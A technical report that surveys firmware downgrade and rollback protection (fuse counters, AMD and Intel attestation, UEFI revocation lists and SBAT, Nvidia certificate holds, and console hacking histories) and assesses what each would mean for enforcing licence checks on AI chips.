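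To lower the setting, an authorised user has to start the Mac in a special mode by holding down the power button, which malware cannot do. The Mac's security processor signs the chosen setting and stores it with an anti-replay value, so malware can't restore an old, weaker setting. Apple could give Macs and iPhones different policies without changing the server, because the policy depends on which signatures each device accepts.

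An AI chip maker could run a similar server without offering an opt-out. Since every request includes a chip number, the server could apply a different minimum to each chip, for example based on the registered owner's country. But the requirement for a fresh approval has to be in code that the owner cannot replace, preferably the boot ROM. If a chip's fixed code already accepts global signatures, the chip will still accept last year's firmware, whatever the server does. Every owner would also depend on the server. If it closed, owners might be unable to reinstall even the current version after a storage failure.

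### At a verifier: AMD's versioned keys

Server processors from AMD and Intel offer confidential computing, which encrypts a customer's virtual machine (a simulated computer running on a shared server) so that the cloud company cannot read it. Before sending secrets, the customer wants evidence that the processor is running firmware without known flaws. The cloud company controls the hardware and might prefer old firmware, so the customer faces much the same problem as a regulator checking an AI chip.

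AMD's implementation of this feature is called SEV-SNP. According to the confidential-computing company enclaive, AMD's earlier implementations relied on the processor to report its own firmware version. That is weak evidence, because someone who exploits a flaw in old firmware may be able to make it report a newer version. SEV-SNP instead ties the firmware version to the key that signs the report.

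AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) defines a separate security version for each of several components, including the boot loader, the SEV-SNP firmware and the microcode that controls how the processor carries out instructions. The processor combines these versions with a secret in its fuses to produce a private signing key, the VCEK, so the key changes whenever any of the versions does.

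The processor can compute the key for its current version or any earlier one, but not for a later one. enclaive explains that this lets it carry secrets from an old version over to a new one. A chain of hashes has this one-way property. With a single version number *v* and a one-way hash function H, each version's secret is the hash of the next version's secret:

*k*(*v* − 1) = H(*k*(*v*))

If firmware at version 3 receives only *k*(3), it can compute *k*(2) and *k*(1) by hashing. Computing *k*(4) would require reversing the hash, which is infeasible. The firmware can therefore sign as an earlier version but not as version 4, even if an attacker controls it completely.

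To check a report, the customer needs a certificate for the key. Anyone can request one from AMD's server by giving the processor's identity and a set of version numbers. AMD then creates the certificate, which lasts for seven years. Each certificate covers one physical processor and one set of firmware, according to an IETF wiki. The customer checks that the certificate leads back to AMD's root key and that the report's signature is valid, then compares the versions in the certificate with its own minimum.

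AMD leaves that minimum to the customer. Its specification has no error message for a version that is too old, and a certificate doesn't expire when someone finds a flaw in the firmware it covers. If the customer checks only that AMD has certified the key, a processor with badly outdated firmware will pass.

AMD's processors also track three firmware versions: the running version, the version the operator has committed to, and the version used for attestation. The processor won't go back to anything older than the committed version. The attested version can't be higher than the committed version, which can't be higher than the running one. A cloud company can therefore try new firmware before committing to it, but can't attest to the new version for its customers while it can still go back. This addresses Petrie's concern about reports that give only the running version.

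This protection depends on keeping secret the root seed from which these keys are derived. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes a software-only extraction of that seed from AMD's EPYC Milan processors. Anyone with the seed could compute the key for every version, including the newest, and make old firmware pass as fully updated.

### At a verifier: Intel's recovery process

Intel's confidential-computing systems, SGX and TDX, also give each component a security version, and Intel issues certificates for a particular machine at a particular set of versions. Intel gives verifiers more guidance than AMD does on which versions are good enough. When Intel fixes a flaw, it usually publishes signed reference data with a new required level, a process it calls TCB recovery (the trusted computing base, or TCB, is everything the system's security depends on). Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* says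 Intel aims to do this twice a year.

A verifier compares a machine's report with the reference data and gets a status such as "UpToDate" or "OutOfDate". The verifier then decides how to respond. Intel's *Platform TCB* gives several example policies. One rejects any machine whose security level dates from before February 15, 2023. Another accepts an outdated machine for up to seven months after the date of its security level. Others depend on which security advisories apply to the machine.

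Intel allows for delay because cloud companies need time to update. Some fixes require new start-up firmware from the server's manufacturer and a restart. Intel warns that if every outdated machine failed verification at once, a large share of a service's users could lose access. It therefore gives new reference data immediately to verifiers that ask for it, and to everyone else after twelve months.

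According to Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*, Intel published the data for a set of TDX flaws on February 10, 2026, but that data does not become the default until February 10, 2027. Until then, a verifier using the default works from older data, such as the data published in August 2025, which became the default only in August 2026. It can therefore rate a machine that lacks the February 2026 fixes as up to date. A regulator that relied on the default would give owners a year to exploit a known flaw.

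The reference data can itself be out of date. Several versions were valid at the same time, so someone could replay an older one to a verifier and make an outdated machine look acceptable. The security company Fortanix says it raised this problem with Intel in September 2024. Intel now publishes a list of the numbers that identify each version of the data, and Fortanix urges verifiers to check that their version is new enough.

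Verification doesn't require a live connection to Intel. Verifiers keep local copies of the reference data, which they have to refresh at least every 30 days. Intel also lets operators register machines in an isolated data centre by carrying files to and from a connected computer. A regulator could use similar arrangements for AI chips in a building with no internet connection, if the owner agreed to take part.

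Intel's minimum can also rise above any version an owner can install. Once Intel stops servicing a processor, it no longer looks for flaws in it or issues fixes. The processor continues to work, but from the next recovery onward it cannot get a positive result under Intel's reference data, even if its owner has installed every update.

### How the three compare

| | On the device | At an installation server | At a verifier |
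|---|---|---|---|
| Works offline? | Yes | Installed software starts offline, but a new installation needs an approval | Yes, if someone carries reports and recent reference data back and forth |
| Reversible? | Not with fuses; rewritable storage may allow a reset | Yes, by approving the old version again | Yes, by changing the verifier's policy |
| Who can change the minimum? | The manufacturer, through signed firmware; on an unlocked phone, the owner | Whoever runs the server, unless the device lets its owner opt out | Each verifier, often using the manufacturer's data |
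| What does an owner who refuses to cooperate lose? | The ability to start old firmware, but only after the minimum has risen | The ability to install old firmware, but not the use of a version already installed | Only what the verifier can withhold |

A manufacturer could combine these methods by raising the minimum on the device through a signed update, using a server to keep owners from installing flawed intermediate releases, and using a verifier to find the chips that never received the update. The verifier would be the easiest part to change after a mistake.

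### When a verifier's rejection matters

Suppose the data centre's owner reinstalls firmware release 8.2, which predates the licence check, and the chip has no minimum version that prevents this. A verifier can detect the downgrade and reject the chip's report, but the chip still computes as fast as before. An owner who rents chips to hospitals that release their decryption keys only to up-to-date machines would lose those customers. But the rejection has no effect on an owner who trains its own models on its own data, because nobody in that process needs to see a report.

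A regulator might try to create that need by refusing to renew the licence of any chip that fails verification. This would work against an owner running release 9.0, which stops without a licence, but not against one who went back to release 8.2, which does not check for a licence. To protect the licence check, the regulator needs either a minimum version enforced on the chip that stops 8.2 from starting or some other benefit that the owner still wants after the downgrade, such as the easier approval for future purchases that Petrie suggests.

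The law could also require owners to submit a valid report every month. A missing or outdated report could then lead to an inspection or a fine, even though the chip was still running. The regulator would need to know which chips exist and who holds them. The holder of a smuggled chip has no reason to send a report, and a verifier cannot reject a chip that never contacts it.

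## Signed lists of revoked firmware

A revocation list can block one bad release without also blocking the good releases before it, as a minimum version would. Suppose release 9.3 of an AI chip's firmware accidentally lets owners skip the licence check, a bug that 9.2 doesn't have and 9.4 fixes. To block 9.3 with a counter, the manufacturer has to give 9.4 a higher security version and raise the minimum. That also blocks 9.2, so an owner whose servers crash on 9.4 can't return to an earlier release. With a revocation list, the manufacturer signs a short file containing the hash of 9.3. Chips that hold the file reject that image and still accept 9.2.

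A list can also revoke a signing key. A version counter can't stop someone who has stolen the key, because they can sign old firmware with any version number. Once the key is on the list, the chip refuses every image that depends on it, including the manufacturer's own good releases. Before listing the key, the manufacturer therefore has to sign those releases again with a new key and get them to owners.

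The chip now starts an image only if the signature is valid, *s* ≥ *m*, and neither the image's hash nor its signing key is in the revocation list *L*.

| | Counter | Revocation list |
|---|---|---|
| What does it block? | Every image below the minimum | Only the images and keys on the list |
| Does it catch an old release that the manufacturer has forgotten? | Yes, if the release has a lower security version | No |
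| How much space does it need? | A fixed number of fuses or a small number in memory | More with each entry |
| How does it reach the chip? | Usually inside the new firmware | Usually as a separate file |
| Can the manufacturer undo it? | Not with fuses | Yes, unless the chip only allows additions |

### The forbidden-signature database on PCs

UEFI is the standard for the firmware that starts a PC. Its secure boot uses two databases in flash memory: db lists the certificates and hashes that the PC accepts, and dbx lists those it rejects. The firmware starts a boot loader only if the loader matches an entry in db and none in dbx. These checks apply to the programs that the firmware starts, not the firmware itself, but a chip could check its own firmware in the same way.

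Each hash in dbx takes up 48 bytes, 32 for the SHA-256 hash and 16 for an identifier showing who added it. A PC typically has 32 kB for the whole list. Ignoring headers, that is enough for

32,768 / 48 ≈ 680 hashes.

The space for dbx, the list of revoked boot software, is ample for one company that signs a few programs, but tight when many companies build and sign their own versions of the same program, as they do with GRUB 2, a boot loader common on Linux. In 2020, a flaw in GRUB 2 called BootHole forced the industry to revoke all of the affected versions. *SBAT.md*, from the Linux boot loader shim, reports that this added 150 hashes and three certificates to dbx and used 10 kB, almost a third of the space. Together with earlier revocations, the list could reach nearly 15 kB, leaving room for only one more revocation as large as BootHole's. *Secure Boot Advanced Targeting (SBAT)*, a developer's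 note in the code of the network boot loader iPXE, puts the limit at a "single-digit number of revocation events".

Banning certificates instead of hashes would save space but also block good programs. Microsoft signs other companies' start-up programs, and one of its certificates generally covers a full year of them. Banning that certificate would block the good ones along with the bad, including the start-up code on many add-in cards.

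An AI chip maker would have less trouble fitting its list in the available space, because it signs all of its own firmware. If it released a new version for a chip every month and later banned them all, room for 680 entries would last more than 50 years. Delivering the list and keeping it current would be harder than finding space for it.

### SBAT brings the counter back

Microsoft cannot sign every Linux update, so it signs shim, which contains the Linux distributor's own certificate and uses it to check GRUB. After BootHole, shim's developers and Microsoft designed Secure Boot Advanced Targeting (SBAT), which replaces long lists of hashes with version numbers.

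Each program that supports SBAT has a component name and a generation number in its signed part. The PC stores a minimum generation for each component. Each time the PC starts, shim checks its own generation against the minimum, then checks each program it loads. When someone finds a flaw in GRUB, every distributor fixes it and raises GRUB's generation number. A single change to the stored minimum then blocks all the old builds. One of the sample lists in the shim document sets minimums for four names in 35 bytes, less than one hash takes up in dbx.

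A distributor can also have a number of its own, for flaws that affect only its builds. The document gives the example of a fictional Vendor C, which makes a mistake when it adds a general GRUB fix to its own version:

| Event | Vendor C's build: GRUB number / own number | Stored minimum: GRUB / Vendor C |
|---|---|---|
| Before the flaw | 3 / 1 | 3 / none |
| Everyone fixes a flaw in GRUB | 4 / 1 | 4 / none |
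| Vendor C fixes its own mistake | 4 / 2 | 4 / 2 |
| Everyone fixes a second flaw in GRUB | 5 / 2 | 5 / none |

In the third row, Vendor C's bad build stops working and other vendors' GRUB builds are unaffected. In the last row, the PC no longer needs a separate minimum for Vendor C, because the new GRUB minimum already excludes the bad build. The list can therefore shrink again, but a list of hashes can't shrink while the PC still has to refuse the old images.

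SBAT is less precise than a hash list. Within one product it works as a counter, so it cannot ban release 9.3 and leave 9.2 usable. A manufacturer can also block a whole product by setting the minimum above its last release. Shim's developers recommend doing this when support for a product ends, because nobody will be looking for flaws in it. An AI chip maker that followed this advice for a discontinued chip would leave its owners with no firmware they could start.

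The stored minimums apply to the whole machine, so if two operating systems share it and an update to one raises the minimum for GRUB, the other's older copy may fail the check. In August 2024, an SBAT update stopped some machines with both Windows and Linux from starting. Burmashev, an Oracle developer, notes in the 2024 talk *SBAT revocation mechanism and managing it in Linux distributions* that vendors' updates that year "caused dual boot failures". Earlier hash revocations had similar effects. In *Inner Workings of UEFI Secure Boot Signature Revocation List (DBX) Updates*, the security blogger Auscitte traces an Ubuntu installation disc's failure to start to a hash in dbx.

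### Old programs that ignore the new rules

Shim, not the PC's firmware, enforces SBAT. Versions of shim before 15.3 don't contain the check, so they will load a GRUB build that SBAT has banned. Anyone who can change a PC's start-up files can replace the current shim with one of these older versions, provided its signature is still valid and its hash is not in dbx.

The security company ESET found 11 shims, all at version 0.9 or earlier, that could be used to bypass Secure Boot (*Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot*, 2026). They came from Linux distributions, diagnostic tools and other software, including an exam system for Finnish schools. The shims would start on any PC that trusted Microsoft's 2011 certificate for third-party software, even if the software they came from was not installed. ESET reported the problem in February 2026, and Microsoft added the 11 hashes to dbx, Secure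 Boot's revocation list, on June 9.

Nobody knows how many more of these programs exist, because public records of approved shims begin in 2017 and there is no complete record of what Microsoft signed before then. A manufacturer can put an image on a revocation list only if it knows the image exists. An AI chip maker that relied on a revocation list would therefore need a complete archive of everything it had signed for each chip, including test builds and versions made for individual customers.

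The 2011 certificate expired on June 27, 2026, but UEFI Secure Boot ignores the expiry date when it checks a signature, so old programs keep starting until someone revokes them. Microsoft warned that PCs without its newer 2023 certificates would be unable to install Secure Boot security updates after June 2026. Those PCs can therefore keep accepting old boot loaders because they can't install the updates that would block them.

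### BlackLotus and the unfinished Windows revocation

BlackLotus is malware that takes control of a PC before Windows starts. It uses a flaw in the Windows boot manager, the program that loads Windows. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but an attacker with administrator rights or physical access could replace the fixed boot manager with an older copy. Its signature was still valid and it was not on the revocation list, so a fully updated PC would run it.

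Microsoft could not put all the vulnerable boot managers in dbx, the Secure Boot revocation list, because they spanned more than ten years of releases. In May 2023, it added only a few old ones to dbx and blocked those for Windows 10 and later with a separate signed policy file. The boot manager read this file and stopped if it was itself banned. Because an attacker could delete the file or restore an older one, the PC's firmware stored a marker that made the policy compulsory and a minimum version for it.

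Microsoft dropped this approach in April 2024 and decided to ban the 2011 certificate behind all the old Windows boot managers. It considered this more reliable than trying to list every bad copy. Microsoft's *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* (2023), a support page that the company has updated since, sets out four steps:

1. Add the new 2023 certificate to the list of trusted certificates.
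2. Install a boot manager signed with the new certificate.
3. Add the 2011 certificate to dbx, which blocks every earlier boot manager.
4. Store a minimum security version for the new boot manager in the PC's firmware.

Step 4 adds a version counter to protect against future flaws. The new boot manager compares its own version with the stored minimum and stops if its version is lower. This check is self-enforced, like the weaker kind described in Nvidia's DRIVE documentation. Microsoft still needs step 3 to block boot managers that don't contain the check.

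A PC cannot start Windows if its owner bans the old certificate before installing a new boot manager, so Microsoft's software prevents owners from applying the steps in the wrong order. Even in the right order, the ban stops old installation discs and recovery drives from working, which an owner would use to repair a PC that won't start. Reformatting the disk does not undo the ban. Some PCs also have firmware that fails to update the lists correctly. Microsoft blocked the change on certain HP and Qualcomm-based machines until the manufacturers fixed their firmware, and warned that some VMware virtual machines would not start after the change.

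For these reasons, Microsoft divided the work into phases. It released the first optional protections in May 2023, simplified them in July 2023, began testing the certificate ban in April 2024 and encouraged organisations to start deploying it in July 2024. In the final phase, Windows updates will apply the ban automatically, with no way for owners to refuse it. Microsoft said this would not happen before January 2026 and promised at least six months' notice. In late August 2026 it had still not announced a date, and PCs still accepted the old boot managers unless someone had chosen to block them. Given the promised notice, the ban could not become compulsory before late February 2027.

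A manufacturer of AI chips would face fewer combinations of hardware and software, and could test a revocation on most of them. It would still have to either leave a known way around the licence check open or risk disabling working chips with a hasty revocation.

### How an owner can keep an old list

A chip can enforce only the list it has. An owner who wants to run release 9.3 could restore an older list that doesn't ban it, or never install the new one.

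UEFI has two defences against restoring an old list. Microsoft normally issues dbx updates that can only add entries, so reinstalling an old update removes nothing, but the list keeps growing. The alternative is to replace the whole list and require each new one to have a later signed timestamp than the stored one. Shim's developers suggested this for SBAT, since a list that can shrink needs another way to block old versions. The timestamp works as a counter, because the PC compares two signed dates without needing today's date.

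Neither defence stops a PC's owner from undoing or skipping a revocation. If a PC won't start, Microsoft's recovery instructions tell the owner to switch off Secure Boot and reset its keys to the factory settings, which restores the PC to its state before the revocation. An AI chip with a governance feature could not offer its owner the same reset. Red Hat's *UEFI Secure Boot* explains that the operating system usually updates dbx, so owners, who control the operating system, can also skip updates.

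The Update Framework (TUF), a specification for secure software updates, addresses rollback and freeze attacks. In a rollback attack, an attacker gives a device older files than it has already received. In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps giving the device the same files so that it does not detect newer ones. TUF uses version numbers against rollback attacks and expiry dates against freeze attacks.

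TUF divides the information about updates among four signed files. The root file lists the trusted keys, and the targets file lists the hashes of the files that devices may download. The snapshot file gives the current version of the targets file. The timestamp file identifies the latest snapshot, and a server signs a new one at regular intervals. If a manufacturer distributed its revocation list this way, a device would fetch it as follows:

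1. Record the current time.
2. Fetch any newer root files one by one. Each must have a version number exactly one higher than the last, and enough signatures from both the old and the new keys. The final one must not have expired.
3. Fetch the timestamp file. Reject it if its version is lower than the last trusted one or if it has expired.
4. Fetch the snapshot and check that it matches the timestamp file. Reject it if it has expired, if it gives a lower version for any file than before, or if a file has disappeared from it.
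5. Fetch the targets file, check that it matches the snapshot, and reject it if it has expired.
6. Fetch the revocation list and check its hash against the targets file.

The version checks depend on the device's record of the last versions it trusted. Go (2022), the programming language project, published a warning that a TUF program called go-tuf was open to rollback attacks. According to AVID (2026), a vulnerability database, go-tuf compared the new version number of most files with zero instead of with the last trusted version, so those files always passed. An AI chip would have the same weakness if its owner could reset the stored version numbers.

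Storing those numbers in fuses would prevent a reset, but would also rule out one of TUF's recovery methods. If an attacker steals signing keys and publishes a file with a very high version number, devices will reject all later genuine files as too old. TUF recovers by replacing the keys and having devices delete their stored version numbers, which a chip could not do if the numbers were in fuses.

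### Why expiry needs a trusted clock

Expiry dates limit how long an owner can benefit from blocking updates. If each revocation list is valid for 30 days, an owner who disconnects the chip on March 1 can use that day's list until March 31, after which the chip can detect that the list has expired. The chip would have to check the date of its stored list regularly, not only during updates, because an owner who blocks updates may never start one.

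When TUF detects the problem, it stops the update, reports a possible attack and leaves any further response to the software that uses it. A warning is no use when the owner is blocking the updates, so the chip has to stop working or limit what it does. That would also affect an honest owner whose network connection had failed, or every owner if the manufacturer's server went down.

The expiry check compares the date in the file with the time on the device. If the owner can keep setting the clock back to March 15, the March list never expires. Checking the list's version number doesn't help, because the owner hasn't replaced the list with an older one. A chip therefore needs either a clock that the owner cannot change or a signed statement of the time from a server. The server's statement must include a nonce to prevent replay, and the owner can block it by cutting the connection. A clock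 inside the chip needs no connection, but it needs power while the chip is off, and the chip must distrust the clock if that power is lost.

A manufacturer could also set the limit in hours of use instead of calendar time. The chip would count the hours it spends computing and require a new list after, say, 700. It wouldn't need to track the date, but the count would need the same protection against being reset as a version number.

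### Nvidia's certificate holds

Nvidia can withdraw approval from individual versions of its GPU firmware and drivers through attestation. The verifier compares the software measurements in a GPU's attestation report with a reference integrity manifest (RIM), a signed file of the values Nvidia expects. According to the IETF's *NVIDIA endorsement distribution API*, Nvidia publishes separate manifests for different versions of the driver and of the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the GPU's circuit board.

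The verifier also checks with Nvidia's server whether the manifest's signing certificate is still valid. If Nvidia has revoked it, that firmware version fails verification even when all the measurements match. Nvidia can therefore reject one version and leave older ones valid, as with a list of hashes. The list of revoked certificates stays on Nvidia's server, so the GPU does not have to store it.

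One reason the server can give for a revocation is a certificate hold, which in X.509, the standard for these certificates, is a temporary revocation that the issuer can later lift. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* has a status for versions on hold and refers readers to the verifier's documentation, which describes an option that lets verification continue when a manifest's certificate is on hold. Nvidia's newer command-line tool has the same option, off by default, so a hold makes verification fail unless the person running the verifier has chosen to allow it. Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, which explains the verifier's results, also includes a warning for certificates on hold.

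Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* uses stronger language for revoked certificates in general, calling the driver or VBIOS "no longer usable" and telling the user to switch to a version that Nvidia has not revoked. The error it describes comes from the verifier, which is software separate from the GPU. Nvidia's documentation describes no step in which the server sends the hold to the GPU or the GPU shuts down because of it.

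Other evidence also suggests that a GPU keeps working when its manifest's certificate is on hold. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) found that when Nvidia's H100 starts up, a processor inside the GPU checks Nvidia's signatures on firmware before running it. The paper describes attestation as a separate function. A hold on the manifest's certificate does not change the firmware's own signature. Nvidia also describes GPUs that can fail attestation after a memory repair, because the repair changes their measurements, but that "continue operating normally".

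As with other attestation-based minimums, an owner can lose only the customers who require attestation because of a hold. Nvidia describes attestation as the gatekeeper for confidential computing.

The verifier can check that its information is current more easily than a chip can, because it has its own clock and network connection. It can send a nonce with each request to Nvidia's certificate server, and the results record whether the reply contained it. The sample reply in Nvidia's *API Documentation* is valid for one day. A verifier run locally still needs this contact, since the setup in Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier* uses the company's online services. For sites with no internet connection, Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes a local store of manifests and certificate statuses. A regulator that accepted results from such a site would need to check how old the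 stored statuses were. It would also need to run the verifier itself or control the verifier's settings, because the owner could otherwise switch on the option to accept firmware on hold.

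## Game consoles: how rollback protection was used and where it failed

Game consoles provide the longest public record of downgrade prevention aimed at a device's owner. Console makers earn much of their money from games, so they want their consoles to run only software they have approved. An owner who wants to run something else can open the console at home and spend years looking for a way. In *Stratégies de défense et d'attaque*, a study from France's cybersecurity agency, Benadjila and Renard (2015) found that the makers' main opponents were at first commercial pirates copying games, and later skilled hobbyists who wanted to run Linux and homemade programs on a closed machine.

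Console makers rarely explain their protections, so most public knowledge comes from the people who broke them. A console's system update usually contains both firmware and an operating system, and one version check can cover both.

### Xbox 360: what the fuses recorded

Microsoft's Xbox 360, released in 2005, has 768 fuses inside its main processor. Benadjila and Renard describe two version counters among them. One counts system updates, up to about 80. The other has 16 steps and sets the minimum version of the boot loader, the first program that the boot ROM starts from flash memory. Microsoft reserved this counter for serious flaws.

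The console also keeps an update number in flash memory. If the fuses have recorded more updates than that number, the console stops and shows red warning lights. An owner can edit flash memory, so the console protects the number with a 16-byte authentication code. It calculates this code from the number, part of the boot software and a secret key in the processor's fuses. Without the key, an owner can't make a valid code that pairs old software with the current number. Copying another console's flash memory doesn't work either, because every console has a different key.

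Hobbyists wanted to downgrade the Xbox 360 to one of two versions of its system software, which Microsoft released on October 31 and November 30, 2006. Both had a flaw that let an owner take over the hypervisor, the most privileged layer of the system, which checks that every program carries a valid signature. *Xbox 360 Hypervisor Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (Anonymous Hacker, 2007) disclosed the flaw in February 2007, after Microsoft had fixed it and most connected consoles had received the fix. Benadjila and Renard knew of no other public flaw in the hypervisor when they wrote eight years later, so an owner with an updated console had to go back to one of those two versions.

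Some owners tried to stop the counter from advancing by removing a small circuit-board part that supplied the voltage for burning fuses. Later updates then left no permanent record. Few people did this, because software could detect that the fuses no longer burned, and Microsoft could then ban the console from its online service. Removing the part also didn't help owners who had already updated.

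### A comparison that leaked the answer

The first widely used downgrade exploited how the boot software checked the authentication code. The software compared the stored code with the correct one byte by byte and stopped at the first difference. A guess with the right first byte therefore took slightly longer to fail, so an attacker could work out the code one byte at a time by measuring the delay.

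Guessing all 16 bytes at once would mean searching through

256¹⁶ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities.

Guessing them separately takes at most

16 × 256 = 4,096 attempts,

and about half that on average. A hobbyist published the method in August 2007. Hackaday's *Timing Attack XBox 360 Kernel Downgrade* (2007) reported on September 22 that it had grown from a proof of concept into a complete release that could downgrade from any kernel. It worked mainly on the first hardware model.

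The attackers left the fuses unchanged and kept the current update number, which still matched them. They then forged a code that attached this number to the original 2005 software. From there they could install Microsoft's own public updates up to a flawed release. The link between the number and the software was weak because it depended on a secret inside the console. If the number had been in the part of the software that Microsoft signed, the leak would have been useless, because checking a signature requires no secret.

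Microsoft rewrote the comparison so that it always took the same amount of time. An owner could undo this fix by reinstalling the old boot loader, so Microsoft also used the second counter to block that loader and sold new models whose hardware was incompatible with it.

### The factory mode and the 2009 update

The Xbox 360 also had a start-up mode for testing consoles in the factory. If the data tying the boot software to a particular console was all zeros, the boot loader treated the console as unfinished and skipped the check on the authentication code. Hobbyists discovered this mode in 2007 but had little use for it, because it started the original 2005 system without any updates, and that version did not contain the hypervisor flaw.

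Microsoft then tried to protect the factory mode with a new release that encrypted the next stage of the boot software with each console's secret key. This should have kept outsiders from reading or replacing that stage. But the same release made the mode more dangerous by letting it apply updates without comparing them with the fuses. Benadjila and Renard suggest that Microsoft wanted to test different system versions in the factory and thought the encryption made this safe. However, the timing attack had already given hobbyists the secret keys of some consoles. They used those keys to read the new code, found the change, and by August 2009 had a way to downgrade every model then on sale.

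In *Modern Game Console Exploitation*, DeBusschere and McCambridge consider this factory setting the real security mistake in the console's design. They credit the fuses with making the earlier attack very hard to spread after Microsoft patched it.

Microsoft responded the same month with an update that replaced the boot loader on every console that installed it, removed the weakness in the factory mode, and advanced the boot loader's fuse counter. Bendel (2009), in *New Xbox 360 Dashboard Update Patches Security Hole*, reported that the update also added a service for buying full games online. Owners who wanted the service also got the security change.

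Replacing a boot loader is risky, because a console whose update fails halfway may never start again. Domke and Steil (2009) warned Xbox 360 owners about this on August 11 in *Dangerous Xbox 360 Update Killing Homebrew*. They led Free60, a project to run Linux on the console, and wanted people to keep the old software. They wrote that about one boot loader update in a thousand goes wrong on other systems, which would put tens of thousands of consoles at risk. Two later papers, one by Benadjila and Renard and the other by DeBusschere and McCambridge, reported that the update did disable one console in a thousand. Neither gives a count of failed consoles, and DeBusschere and McCambridge cite the warning as their source, so the figure is best read as a prediction. At that rate, an operator updating 10,000 AI chips would lose about ten.

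By the time Free60 published its technical report in November 2009, the update had closed the route for everyone who had installed it, according to *Xbox 360*, a technical history of the console. Microsoft also programmed the boot software of later models never to start the two flawed releases, in effect giving it a revocation list.

### Faults that made the version number irrelevant

In August 2011, hobbyists published an attack that didn't need an old version. They found that a very short electrical pulse on the processor's reset line set some of its working values to zero without restarting it. The boot loader treated zero as a match when it compared two hashes, so a pulse at the right moment could make it accept software that Microsoft had never signed.

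On later models, attackers targeted an even earlier stage. Microsoft had split the boot loader into two parts, and the second part contained the check against the fuses. Attackers used a fault to replace the second part before any code had read the fuses. Advancing the counter could not prevent this, because the code that enforced it no longer ran. Microsoft tried to fix older models with new boot loaders, but hobbyists adapted the attack. Benadjila and Renard found effective protection only in a hardware revision that appeared in 2014.

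The attacker has to repeat such a fault at every restart, but on the Xbox 360 this was easy to automate. Hobbyists soldered a small board into the console that repeated the pulse at every start until it worked, which took less than 30 seconds on average on older models. Companies also sold the boards ready-made. Developing the attack took skill, but after that each console needed only a cheap part and some soldering. An AI chip's owner could likewise spread the cost of developing an attack over thousands of chips, if the attack could be automated.

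The Xbox 360's hypervisor withstood attacks for longer than its boot process did. Free60's *Bad Update Hack* describes a hypervisor flaw, published in February 2025, that lets owners run unsigned code on any model using software alone. The person who found it had looked through many of the hypervisor's functions nearly 15 years earlier and found nothing useful, according to *Hacking the Xbox 360 Hypervisor Part 2*. The flaw affects the system version of November 2019, which was still the latest in October 2025. Owners therefore don't have to downgrade to use it, and a version counter can't help unless Microsoft releases a newer version that fixes it.

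### Nintendo Switch: a check in replaceable code

The Nintendo Switch, released in 2017 with an Nvidia Tegra chip, uses a simpler rule. Each system release has a set number of fuses that should be blown. It blows more if there are too few and will not start if there are too many. *vvv faq*, from the hacking group ReSwitched, explains that most fuses in the chip hold factory data, but one range remains writable after sale and is used to count updates.

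The count doesn't rise with every release. A table by the developer jonluca gives these values for consoles sold to the public:

| System version | Blown fuses expected |
|---|---:|
| 1.0.0 | 1 |
| 3.0.0 | 3 |
| 5.0.0 to 5.1.0 | 6 |
| 7.0.0 to 8.0.1 | 9 |
| 8.1.0 | 10 |
| 10.0.0 to 10.0.4 | 13 |

The fuses allow an owner to go from 8.0.1 back to 7.0.0, but not from 8.1.0 back to 8.0.1. The required fuse count therefore works like a security version, although Nintendo raised it often. On consoles that were not for retail sale, the count stayed at one from version 3.0.0 through at least 10.0.4, so the fuses blocked almost no downgrades. A regulator that relied on the counters in AI chips would have to find out whether the manufacturer's development and test chips followed the same rules, and who had them.

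The fuse comparison happens in boot code that Nintendo can update, after the chip's boot ROM has run. In 2018, ReSwitched disclosed a flaw in the boot ROM's recovery mode, which accepts code over USB. The ROM mishandled USB data in a way that let an owner run unsigned code before the fuse comparison. The owner could then start the console with a boot loader that skipped the comparison.

*How the Nintendo Switch prevents downgrades by irreparably blowing its own fuses* (2018) reported that about 15 million consoles were vulnerable and that no update could repair them. Its author added in 2020 that starting in recovery mode bypassed the fuse checks entirely. The fuses still have some effect on these consoles because Nintendo's own boot loader reads them. *FuseCheck*, a tool for modified consoles, shows whether the official system will still start with the current fuse count.

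Nintendo could repair new consoles but had no way to patch the boot ROM of those already in people's homes. SwitchBrew's *Fuses*, part of a technical reference written by hobbyists, explains that at start-up this Tegra chip's boot ROM reads patches stored in fuses and uses them to override parts of its own code. *Nintendo reportedly rolling out new more hack proof Switch hardware* (2018) reported that by July 2018 new consoles that resisted the attack were reaching shops, and that the hacker SciresM suspected Nintendo was burning such a patch in the factory. These consoles came with system version 4.1.0, which was several months out of date, but that did not matter because the repair was in the chip.

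A new version of the chip in 2019 closed the easy route through the USB cable. Later that year, hackers announced tools that they said would work on every model. The Switch 2, released in 2025, has a newer Nvidia chip that Nintendo chose after the flaw in the old one was public. Nintendo has not published how the Switch 2's version check works, and the fuse counts known for the first Switch do not show how well the newer console resists tampering by its owner. Nintendo still maintains the system software for both consoles and released version 23.5.0 on November 9, 2026. Owners of a first-generation Switch made before mid-2018 can still run their own code whatever version they install.

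### PlayStation 3: removing Linux after sale

The PlayStation 3 is the closest console parallel to a licence check added by an update. Sony sold it with OtherOS, a feature that let owners install Linux. Researchers valued this because the console's processor was well suited to parallel calculations, so with Linux it could serve as an inexpensive scientific computer.

In early 2010 the hacker George Hotz described an attack on the PlayStation 3's hypervisor that combined software running under Linux with a deliberately induced electrical fault. Sony responded in April with system update 3.21, which removed OtherOS, the feature that let owners install Linux. Owners could refuse the update and keep Linux, but they would then lose access to the PlayStation Network, Sony's online service, and could not play new games that required later software. Some owners sued Sony.

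What an owner lost by refusing the update depended on how they used the console. Someone who mainly played online had to give up either Linux or online play. A laboratory that used a rack of consoles for calculations did not need the PlayStation Network, so it could keep the old software. An AI developer that trains models on its own chips is in much the same position as the laboratory.

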